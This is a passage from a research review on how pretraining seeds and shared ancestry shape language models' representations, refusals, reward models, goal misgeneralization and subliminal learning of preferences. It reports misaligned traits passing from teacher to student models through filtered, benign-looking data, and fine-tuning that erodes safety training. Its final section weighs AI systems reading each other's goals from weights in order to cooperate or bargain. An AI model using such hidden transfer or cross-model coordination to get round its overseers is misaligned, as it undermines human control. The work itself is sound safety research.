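|---|---|---|
| Similarity of best-matching heads, layer 5 of an eight-layer model | 1 | About 0.70 |
| Layer of the main previous-token head, Pythia-14M | The same in every run | 3 or 4 |
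| Correlation between the effects of removing matched components, bracket networks | About 1 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The last row comes from McCann's own experiments. After aligning two bracket networks as closely as possible, McCann removed each of the ten heads and MLPs in turn and measured how much the loss rose. The networks' outputs were almost identical, but the harm from removing a component in one only moderately predicted the harm from removing its counterpart in the other. The weights did not match after alignment either. McCann accepts that different weights can produce the same activations up to a rotation. The claim is therefore about the residual stream, and runs could still divide the computation differently between heads and MLPs.

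No one has yet tested both attention patterns and the rotation on the same runs, and Bali and colleagues' models differ from Pythia-70m in design and data. The residual streams of their runs may also be close to rotations of each other, even though the heads that write to them are not.

A rotation can also match two networks well by one measure and leave much unexplained by another. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports this for language models trained separately on different languages, which have less in common than runs that differ only in seed. After a single rotation, the nearest French representation to an English one was the correct counterpart in about 98% of cases at the best layer. But the remaining difference was spread over many dimensions, mostly outside the directions in which the target model's activations vary most, and more flexible mappings did not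 improve the matching. If runs with different seeds differ in the same way, a rarely active feature could be missing from one of them without much affecting how well the rotation fits.

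## Whether the differences reach behaviour and later learning

Sibling runs usually score about the same on data like their training data. Their internal differences therefore matter in practice only if they affect something else, such as how a model handles unfamiliar inputs or what it learns from further training. Early evidence that models with equal scores can differ in these ways came from fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 100 times on one task. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

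### Different rules from one pretrained model

The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that reverse who does what, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets every such pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

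Random guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy did only modestly better than chance on these sentences. The copies differed in how much they relied on a shortcut. They were reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories in the test, so the rules they learned varied only in some areas.

The copies that used sentence structure also differ in their weights from those that relied on shared words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the two kinds lie in separate low-loss regions. Grouping the copies by their accuracy on these sentences gives almost the same result as grouping them by the loss barriers between them.

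Small differences between runs can be noise from a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a task called MRPC. For the smaller size, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be only 0.21 points with an unlimited test set. Real differences between the runs therefore made up about 7% of the variance (0.21² / 0.80²). For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so about 86% of the variance was real. Test-set noise could explain gaps of about a point between copies of BERT, but not a range from 0% to 66%.

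### How the pretraining seed affects fine-tuning

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all their copies from one pretrained BERT, so their results show what effect randomness in fine-tuning can have, but not the effect of the pretraining seed. Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park tested both in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers from different seeds on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by an arbitrary code and never gave its coordinates, so a model had to infer the cities' locations from the statements.

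They then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to give the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed cities from both groups, and an answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct.

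The final pretraining losses of all 278 runs lay within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50:

| Best accuracy on mixed questions | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 3 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| 0.205 or less | 216 |

On mixed questions, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.06, and always naming the most frequent angle gives 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models that never saw the two groups together in pretraining reached up to 0.20. By this standard, 62 of the 278 runs generalized. The others had usually learned the fine-tuning task too. The median accuracy on unmixed questions was 0.89, and runs that failed on mixed questions did as well on unmixed ones as runs that succeeded.

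Pretraining loss did not predict well which runs would generalize. It explained about 17% of the variance in accuracy, and only two of the 15 best runs were among the 27 with the lowest loss. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each had first reached the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

To compare the effects of the two seeds, Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen runs ten times each. If s_P is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and s_F the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs of the same model, the share of the variance due to the pretraining run is

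share = s_P² / (s_P² + s_F²)

With s_P = 0.036 and s_F = 0.021, the share is about 75%, or 74% when calculated from the unrounded values. A second test, with 14 fine-tuning seeds for each of seven runs, gave 90%, but Yang and Park had picked those runs to cover the whole range of scores, which raises the share.

The fine-tuning seed mattered most for runs near the threshold. One of these scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on that seed, while the two poor runs in the same test never scored above 0.10. This may reconcile the result with McCoy and colleagues' experiment. BERT could have been a borderline case for the sentences they tested, so that small differences in fine-tuning pushed a copy towards one rule or the other.

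To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Yang and Park took ten runs and pretrained new models with every combination of one run's initial weights and another's data order. A run's original score was barely correlated with how well its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best of the 90 new combinations scored 0.36, while the two runs whose weights and data order it used had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

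Yang and Park conclude that a good result depends on the combination of initial weights and data order, but they pretrained each combination only once. If rounding noise alone can turn a good run into a poor one, the scores would look just as unpredictable, and no combination would be inherently better than another. Pretraining a few combinations several times would distinguish these explanations.

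### Copying a representation and copying outputs

These results do not show that the runs' internal representations cause the differences in fine-tuning. To test this, Yang and Park tried to give a poor run the representation of a good one. They continued the poor run's pretraining and added a penalty for the distance between its activations after the fifth of six layers, h₅, and those of the good run, the teacher:

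penalty = ‖h₅(x) − h₅,teacher(x)‖²

They then fine-tuned the model and kept the penalty during this training. The teacher had not been trained on the fine-tuning task, so it could not supply the answers. For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities instead. The table shows the resulting accuracy on mixed questions for two poor runs.

| Treatment | First poor run | Second poor run |
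|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its outputs, with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copying its representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the teacher's outputs did make the models' predictions more like the teacher's, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.060 to 0.026 in one case and from 0.095 to 0.021 in the other. But the poor runs had already agreed with the teacher on the most likely token 81% of the time, so the outputs may have contained little information about what made the teacher's representation better. Yang and Park compare this to experiments in which a preference passed from one model to another through unrelated data only when the two shared a base model.

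Copying the representation once was not enough. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty during fine-tuning, one poor run reached 0.20 and then fell back to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. So the penalty works partly by stopping fine-tuning from undoing the change.

Across 274 teachers and one poor run, the poor run's score rose with the teacher's (a correlation of 0.70). Each teacher's score came from fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from its own activations. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, scores from ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the benefit (−0.21). Yang and Park's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a representation, so the resulting score reflects both how good the representation was and how much of it fine-tuning preserved.

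The copied runs were still far less accurate than the task allows. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the residual stream throughout training, and accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Adding the coordinates of the wrong cities left it at 0.17. They did not identify which property of a naturally learned representation matters for accuracy. Simple summaries of its geometry, such as effective rank, had correlations of at most 0.16 with accuracy.

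These results also suggest that sibling runs differ by more than a rotation. If a rotation were the only difference, plain gradient descent would change both runs in the same way apart from that rotation, and they should fine-tune about equally well. Yang and Park used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately, so the match would not be exact. But a sevenfold range in accuracy, most of it due to the pretraining run, is more than one would expect from a rotation alone.

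Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on ten runs each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They invented 400 people who live in 60 cities in 20 countries, and fine-tuned the models on statements giving each person's city and each city's country. The models also learned to name the country for 240 of the people. Yang and Park then tested them on the countries of the other 160, which a model can work out by combining two facts it has learned. The table shows the results for the Pythia-160M run that had done worst with ordinary fine-tuning.

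| Treatment of Pythia-160M | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.222 |
| Penalty for moving away from its own activations, layer 10 | 0.256 |
| Penalty for distance from a strong run's activations, layer 10 | 0.403 |

The fair comparison is between 0.256 and 0.403, because holding the activations steady accounts for part of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. All four fine-tuning runs with the strong run's activations beat all four runs with the model's own. Copying layer 2 did not bring this benefit. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, copying layer 20 or 22 from either of two strong runs beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings, but copying earlier layers added little or did harm. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

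The experiment covers three weak runs and one artificial task, and the reported scores are the best each model reached during fine-tuning. It still shows that copying activations from a sibling run can change what a language model learns later.

### Which requests a model refuses

Safety training is another kind of later learning. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models with one billion weights, each pretrained on one of 25 data collections. They used three pretraining seeds for each collection and two safety-training seeds for each pretrained model, which makes 150 models. They took 20 responses from each model to every prompt in a fixed set, measured how often it refused each prompt, and correlated these refusal rates between pairs of models.

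Because each rate comes from only 20 responses, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured correlation r by the reliability ρ of the two sets of rates:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two separate samples from the same model. If it is 0.95 for both models, a measured correlation of 0.80 between them becomes 0.84 after correction.

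| What two models have in common | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights (shared-base models) | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, initial weights and data order (same-seed reruns) | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data (sibling runs) | 0.811 |
| None of these | 0.779 |

The last row is the baseline for the others. Its models had different pretraining data but still correlated at about 0.78, because they had the same design and safety training and because some requests are harder for any model to refuse. Training on the same data raises the correlation by only 0.03 above this baseline, while starting from the same pretrained weights raises it by 0.21. In all 25 recipes, models that started from the same weights had the highest correlation and models with different data had the lowest.

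The same-seed reruns all used one data recipe. For that recipe, sibling runs averaged 0.814 and shared-base models averaged 0.985, and repeating a pretraining run from its own seed closed less than a fifth of that gap. All three same-seed pairs (0.839 to 0.851) scored slightly higher than all three sibling pairs (0.793 to 0.833), but this comparison covers only one original run.

Chang and colleagues also tested initial weights and data order separately. Models that shared neither correlated at 0.823, and models that shared only one correlated at 0.822, whichever one it was. This agrees with Yang and Park's finding that reusing only the initial weights or only the data order of a good run makes little difference. The same-seed reruns suggest that reusing both makes little difference too. The particular set of weights that pretraining produced is the best predictor of which requests a model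 refuses.

Other work also suggests that the source of randomness matters less than its presence. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations produced about as much variation between runs as a new seed did.

The pretraining data has a larger influence on how often a model refuses overall, which a correlation doesn't measure. Suppose one model refuses three prompts 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and another refuses them 40%, 60% and 80% of the time. Their rates correlate perfectly, although the second model refuses more. When Chang and colleagues compared the models' average rates, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide (12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%), so it is uncertain whether the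 data recipe accounts for more of the variance than the pretraining run.

### Learned preferences

Seeds also affect reward models, which learn to score responses to a prompt by how much people would prefer them. Developers use these scores to train language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from five seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The pretraining seed also changed which part of the pretraining data a model saw, so these are not quite sibling runs.

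For two of the three tasks, the reward models learned from pairs of responses that people had compared. The probability that a person prefers response y₂ to y₁ depends on the difference between their scores:

P(y₂ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y₂) − r(y₁)])

If a reward model scores one response 1 point higher than another, the probability that the first is preferred is 73%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability, so two reward models can assign different scores and still imply the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this source of apparent disagreement by adding a term to the loss that keeps the scores of each pair centred near zero.

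On new examples like the training data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their choice between summaries matched people's preference 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each had to choose the best of 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. Some of these disagreements could be between responses that were nearly tied. The stronger evidence is that reward models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen responses significantly lower than reward models from the same pretraining run did.

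The disagreement between reward models grew when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to earn high scores from one of them. The language model moved towards responses that this reward model scored highly, including some that it scored too highly. Again, reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run.

All the reward models shared some errors. Language models trained with several reward models together still learned to write overlong summaries or rely on stock formats. The preference data or the shared design must therefore determine part of what a reward model learns, whatever the seed.

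Fine-tuning seeds can matter even when nearly all the weights are the same. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data. They share one frozen language model, and each has only about 2,000 weights of its own, which turn the language model's activations into a score. Their scores still differed by more than a constant offset.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions and compared the results on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a question is worded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, and changing the fine-tuning seed mainly changed how strong a bias was. However, OLMo and T5 differ in design and data as well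 as in seed, so this is evidence that pretraining as a whole affects biases, but not that the pretraining seed does.

### Misaligned behaviour after further training

Fine-tuning a model on harmless instructions can weaken its earlier safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with two language models, two sets of instructions and five seeds. In every case, the fine-tuned models complied with more unsafe requests than before, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. The widest gap was in a model with one billion weights, which complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. The typical effect of the seed is smaller, because this is the most extreme case and the gap includes chance in the sampling of responses.

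In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If training could reach several solutions that fit the narrow examples equally well, some of them might not spread the behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that don't spread it by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varying how the learning rate changed during training. They found no run that fitted the examples as well as the others and behaved clearly better on other questions.

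This suggests that underspecification has limits, at least for one pretrained model and one set of examples. But Zhang and colleagues concede that all their runs may have reached the same solution. Changing the learning rate is a weak test of whether other solutions exist, because pretrained networks are much harder to make diverge from one another. They also did not vary the pretraining seed, which made the larger difference in the experiments by Yang and Park and by Chang and colleagues.

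Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, gave more varied results. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) rewarded a model with 120 billion weights for giving risky advice, after training it on documents meant to confine such behaviour to a specially marked context. They tried several sets of documents and repeated the reinforcement learning from different seeds.

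Misaligned behaviour appeared at widely different points across seeds. With every set of documents but one, it spread beyond the marked context in at least one run. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for following instructions, and this ability rose steadily in all runs. An average over seeds would describe that ability well, but could hide that misalignment spread in only some runs.

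All of these runs started from the same pretrained weights. Chang and colleagues' shared-base models also started from common weights, but they refused almost exactly the same requests as each other. One possible reason the results differ is that Chang and colleagues' safety training used a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses become its training data, so an early chance difference can affect everything it learns afterwards. This explanation is untested, because the two experiments also differ in model, task and measure.

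### From behaviour to goals

None of these studies directly measures a model's goals, meaning the outcomes it tries to bring about by whatever means the situation allows. McCoy and colleagues measured which rule a model applies to sentences, Chang and colleagues measured how often it refuses a request, and Eisenstein and colleagues measured how it ranks responses. Two models could have the same goals even if they refuse different requests, and they could also refuse the same requests for different reasons. O'Brien and colleagues' tests include the question "What are your goals?", but the answers are only what the model writes about itself.

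Experiments with simulated agents show that different goals can fit the same training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often skipped it and went skilfully to the end. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had fitted the training levels equally well. In an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples and shields in a world with monsters. If they train only on short episodes, in which monsters are still around, they can do well either by always preferring shields to apples or by preferring them only when there are monsters.

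To test whether the seed affects which goal an agent pursues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a coloured line in a small maze. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the line and others for the gem. Trained agents still typically reached a goal in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. Only the seed differed between runs, but it also determined which mazes each agent trained in.

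The researchers trace the split to how the agents see colour. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by its red part, its green part or both. When the agents had to choose between a red and a green line against a black background, about equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line, so something besides colour must also differ between the agents.

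Some preferences were rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 has such a preference, a researcher who trains 100 runs has about an 18% chance of seeing it.

Even these experiments don't show whether the agents' goals differ. The agents may all have learned to pursue the object that earned a reward, and differ only in how they recognise it. The same pattern of choices between two unfamiliar objects would appear if the agents instead recognised both equally well but valued them differently.

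## Which shared ancestry lets a preference pass from one model to another

Another way to compare the insides of two models is to train one on text the other wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on a preference even when the text is unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers prompt a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

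Teachers can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned teachers passed on some of their misalignment through answers to benign prompts, even after a filter removed the answers that looked misaligned.

Subliminal learning tests whether two models are alike internally. A student model is trained on numbers written by a teacher model that prefers cats. The numbers contain no reference to cats, but the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way that depends on its weights. The student acquires the preference only if learning to write those numbers also makes it favour cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed on when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their models came from different initial weights.

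### Why a shared starting point should help

Cloud and colleagues explained this result with a mathematical argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, write out the student's step for a squared-error loss. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and that acquiring the preference moves the teacher to θ₀ + d. The student, with weights θ, then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs f on some inputs x:

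student's loss = ½‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀ + d)‖²

Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at θ₀. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. With a learning rate η, the student's first step is therefore

step = η Jᵀ[f(x, θ₀ + d) − f(x, θ₀)] ≈ η JᵀJd

and its product with the teacher's movement is

step · d ≈ η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If the teacher reached d by one small gradient step on its own task, the student's step also tends to reduce the loss on that task, although the student never trains on it.

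For example, suppose a network has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher moved by d = (3, 1). The teacher's output rises by 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. With η = 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 · 5 · (1, 2) = (0.5, 1), and its product with d is 2.5. If a student from another run also has to raise its output by 5 but has J = (−2, 1), its step is (−1, 0.5). The product is then −2.5, so the argument's guarantee does not extend to such a student.

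The argument covers one small training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

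The student's training gradient was almost perpendicular to the gradient for learning digits, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three outputs about as well as before. The very small but consistent overlap was therefore enough to pass on the skill.

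For language models, the "shared initialization" in this argument is the pretrained model from which teacher and student both start, not the random weights before pretraining. The argument therefore applies to models that share a pretrained base. It gives no reason to expect transfer between two models pretrained separately from the same random weights, because they end up far apart, but it doesn't rule out such transfer.

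### Varying the ancestry one factor at a time

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student models had in common, mainly using Pythia-160M and PolyPythias runs of the same size. These models only continue text, so the researchers trained each teacher to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with "dog", "cat", "lion" or "pig". Each student then trained on 10,000 of its teacher's number lists. Control students trained on lists from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference. The gain is the student's probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal on 50 new phrases, minus its matched control's probability.

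Tang and colleagues repeated this with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student scored higher than every control for the same two base models and animal.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
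| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither (sibling runs) | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians cover only the runs above every control, so they understate the drop. In the last row, 0.8 points is the median gain among the most successful fifth of the runs. When Tang and colleagues averaged all runs, shared-base models gained about 34 points more than sibling runs. Sharing only the initial weights raised the average gain by about 2 points compared with sharing neither, and sharing only the data order did not raise it significantly.

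Transfer between sibling runs was rare, but more common than chance would explain. In the last row, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance would produce more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. One student gained 61 points. However, the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text.

The drop in the table isn't explained by some models being poor teachers or poor students. Tang and colleagues found that these two abilities develop separately during pretraining, so some checkpoints teach better than they learn. But when they kept the teachers and their number lists fixed and changed only the student's base model, students from the teacher's own base did better throughout training in 70 of 72 comparisons. In the other two, students whose base had the same initial weights and data order as the teacher's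 base eventually overtook them.

For the third row of the table, Tang and colleagues pretrained two models with new initial weights, because they found a problem with the PolyPythias runs that were meant to differ from Pythia-160M only in their initial weights. At the first training step, these runs' weights were identical to Pythia-160M's. Tang and colleagues also reran Pythia-160M from its original seed on different hardware. Transfer between this rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that share initial weights but not data order. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, same-seed reruns also had much less similar refusal rates than shared-base models did.

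The advantage of shared initial weights did not appear in a second family of models, one-billion-weight OLMo models tested with a preference for elephants. In this test, different pretraining data meant a different corpus, not just the same documents in a different order. Among models that shared a base, 86% of runs beat every control, with a median gain of 9.6 points. The figures were 37% and 2.1 points for models that shared only initial weights, 48% and 3.4 points for those that shared only a corpus, and 37% and 2.5 points for those that shared neither. The differences among these three mismatched groups were not significant. A different corpus may remove whatever shared initial weights preserve when two models train on the same documents.

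Preferences passed between sibling runs hardly more often than between unrelated models. For the dog preference, 14.4% of runs between Pythia siblings beat every control, compared with 14.0% between Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture, size and corpus. The median gain was larger between siblings, at 5.6 points compared with 2.5.

All these results come from training on numbers that the teacher wrote. Tang and colleagues also had the student write ordinary text and learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The preference then passed between sibling runs about as well as between shared-base models. But these probabilities include those of the animal names, whose meaning doesn't depend on the network's internals. Tang and colleagues also tried a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely next tokens. When they excluded 43 such animal tokens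 from it, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. This kind of transfer is therefore poor evidence that two networks are alike inside.

### What carries the preference

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the prompt "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations. Training on the teacher's numbers then gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they reversed the student's change along the vector it had learned, more than half of the preference disappeared.

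This account explains why some preferences transfer better than others. Of 16 animals, students mostly acquired preferences for those where adding the animal's vector directly also changed the model's stated favourite. The account could also explain why transfer depends on a shared base. A "cat" vector makes any model talk about cats, but its side effects on numbers are specific to one model. In a test, adding an OLMo model's own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model had written under the same prompts.

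Transfer could still work between models with different directions for "cat". If a sibling were an exact rotation of the teacher's base, its links between cats and numbers would rotate too, and it should learn the same preference from the same lists. For transfer to fail, the "cat" direction must affect the numbers differently in the two models. The drop in transfer between sibling runs therefore suggests, like Yang and Park's fine-tuning results, that the runs differ by more than a rotation. The same reservation applies, because Tang and colleagues' main experiments also used AdamW.

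Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose that the links between a model's preference and the numbers it writes are mostly accidental. A model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and any model trained on similar text could learn that association. But a prompt about cats can also shift the numbers through interference between unrelated parts of the network, and another model would need the same interference to recover the preference.

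To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened the transfer if learned associations carried the preference. This explains why a shared base matters so much, but not why some preference passes between different architectures. Giving the teacher and student different noise would be a stronger test, because it should weaken the transfer if the explanation is right.

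Hadley and Gultepe also found a limit to the steering-vector account. Students of teachers with an added steering vector learned a similar vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired the preference. Blank and colleagues had found such a vector in students of prompted teachers, but they used other models, so the result may depend on the model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports the finding for steered teachers, reporting that the change in the student is concentrated at the layers where the researchers had steered the teacher.

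A simpler possibility is that the preference passes through how often the teacher writes each number. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in a set of lists with an independent random draw, using the frequencies with which the teacher began its lists with each number. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. Students still acquired 40–92% of the usual preference in three Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the importance of frequencies seems to vary between models.

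Frequencies describe the signal but don't explain why a student would connect it with dogs. When Tang and colleagues kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to different numbers, transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons. Transfer therefore depends on which numbers have which frequencies, so the student needs a link between particular numbers and dogs. The frequency account is compatible with either of the others and needs one of them to explain why a shared base helps.

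### Why transfer is not reading

The drop in preference transfer from shared-base models to sibling runs shows that sibling runs respond differently to training on the same numbers, but not that they lack each other's main features. Two networks could represent dogs, numbers and preferences in similar ways and differ only in the weak accidental links between those concepts. Subliminal learning may depend on those links. If so, it is a sensitive test for small differences but a poor measure of overall similarity.

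A student can also acquire a preference without identifying it. Each training step changes the student's weights to make the teacher's numbers more likely, and the preference changes as a side effect. Hadley and Gultepe note that when Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of the teacher's examples in a prompt, models could not identify the preference behind them.

Reading the preference from weights takes a different method. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, fine-tuned students on numbers from teachers that loved a certain animal or colour. They then scored each of 12,688 English words w by how strongly the weight changes ΔW write along the word's direction τ in the base model:

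score(w) = Σ ‖τᵀΔW‖², summed over the matrices that write to the residual stream

The right word ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method requires no training on the teacher's numbers, but it requires the base model's weights to calculate ΔW and find the word directions.

Even when a preference transfers, the student can pick up its topic but little of the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats, then asked the students which animal they love. Students of the cat-hating teacher named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

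## What a model could learn of a sibling's goals from its weights

Game theory gives one reason to ask whether an AI system could read another system's goals from its weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each. The result can change if each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it chooses. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", each gets 3 points, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

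One AI system can copy and examine another's weights. If two systems could read each other's goals this way, they might be able to trust each other or strike a bargain without relying on promises. A shared design might make the goals easier to read.

A test for identical programs would not help sibling runs. Even a rerun with the same seed ends with different weights, so a system that accepts only exact copies of itself would reject it. Models that share a base also fail the test once one of them is trained further. A system would have to work out from different weights whether the goals are the same.

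Even a perfect reading of the weights would leave some questions open. Two systems can have the same goal and still compete, for example if each tries to take sole control of the same computers. Some goals are also not in the weights. Amjith and colleagues prompted a teacher model to love cats, but its weights were those of the ordinary base model, so nobody could have found the preference by inspecting them.

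To read a sibling's goal from its weights, a model would have to align the sibling's internals with its own, find what represents a goal, show that this drives the sibling's behaviour, and rule out other goals it might have missed.

### Aligning the two interiors

Shared-base models need almost no alignment, because fine-tuning usually leaves the original model's coordinates in place. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, relied on this when they compared fine-tuned language models with the models they came from. They ran both on 10,000 ordinary texts, took a middle layer's activations h at each of the first five tokens, and subtracted them entry by entry:

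δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still pointed to the fine-tuning's topic. This would not have worked if the two models used different coordinates. The method did about as well when the researchers subtracted the activations of an earlier ancestor that predated the model's chat training. But coordinates can drift during fine-tuning. In Gemma 3 1B, the activations had changed so much that restoring their original values along almost any direction did some harm.

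The same subtraction would be meaningless for sibling runs, because their residual streams differ by roughly a random rotation. Researchers find that rotation by running both networks on the same text, so aligning them this way requires more than the weights. Matching weights directly has worked poorly. When McCann gave sibling bracket networks the same frozen input and output weights, the largest mean squared difference between corresponding weight matrices fell from about 7.5 to about 0.5, still far above the 0.001 McCann had set as the standard for a match.

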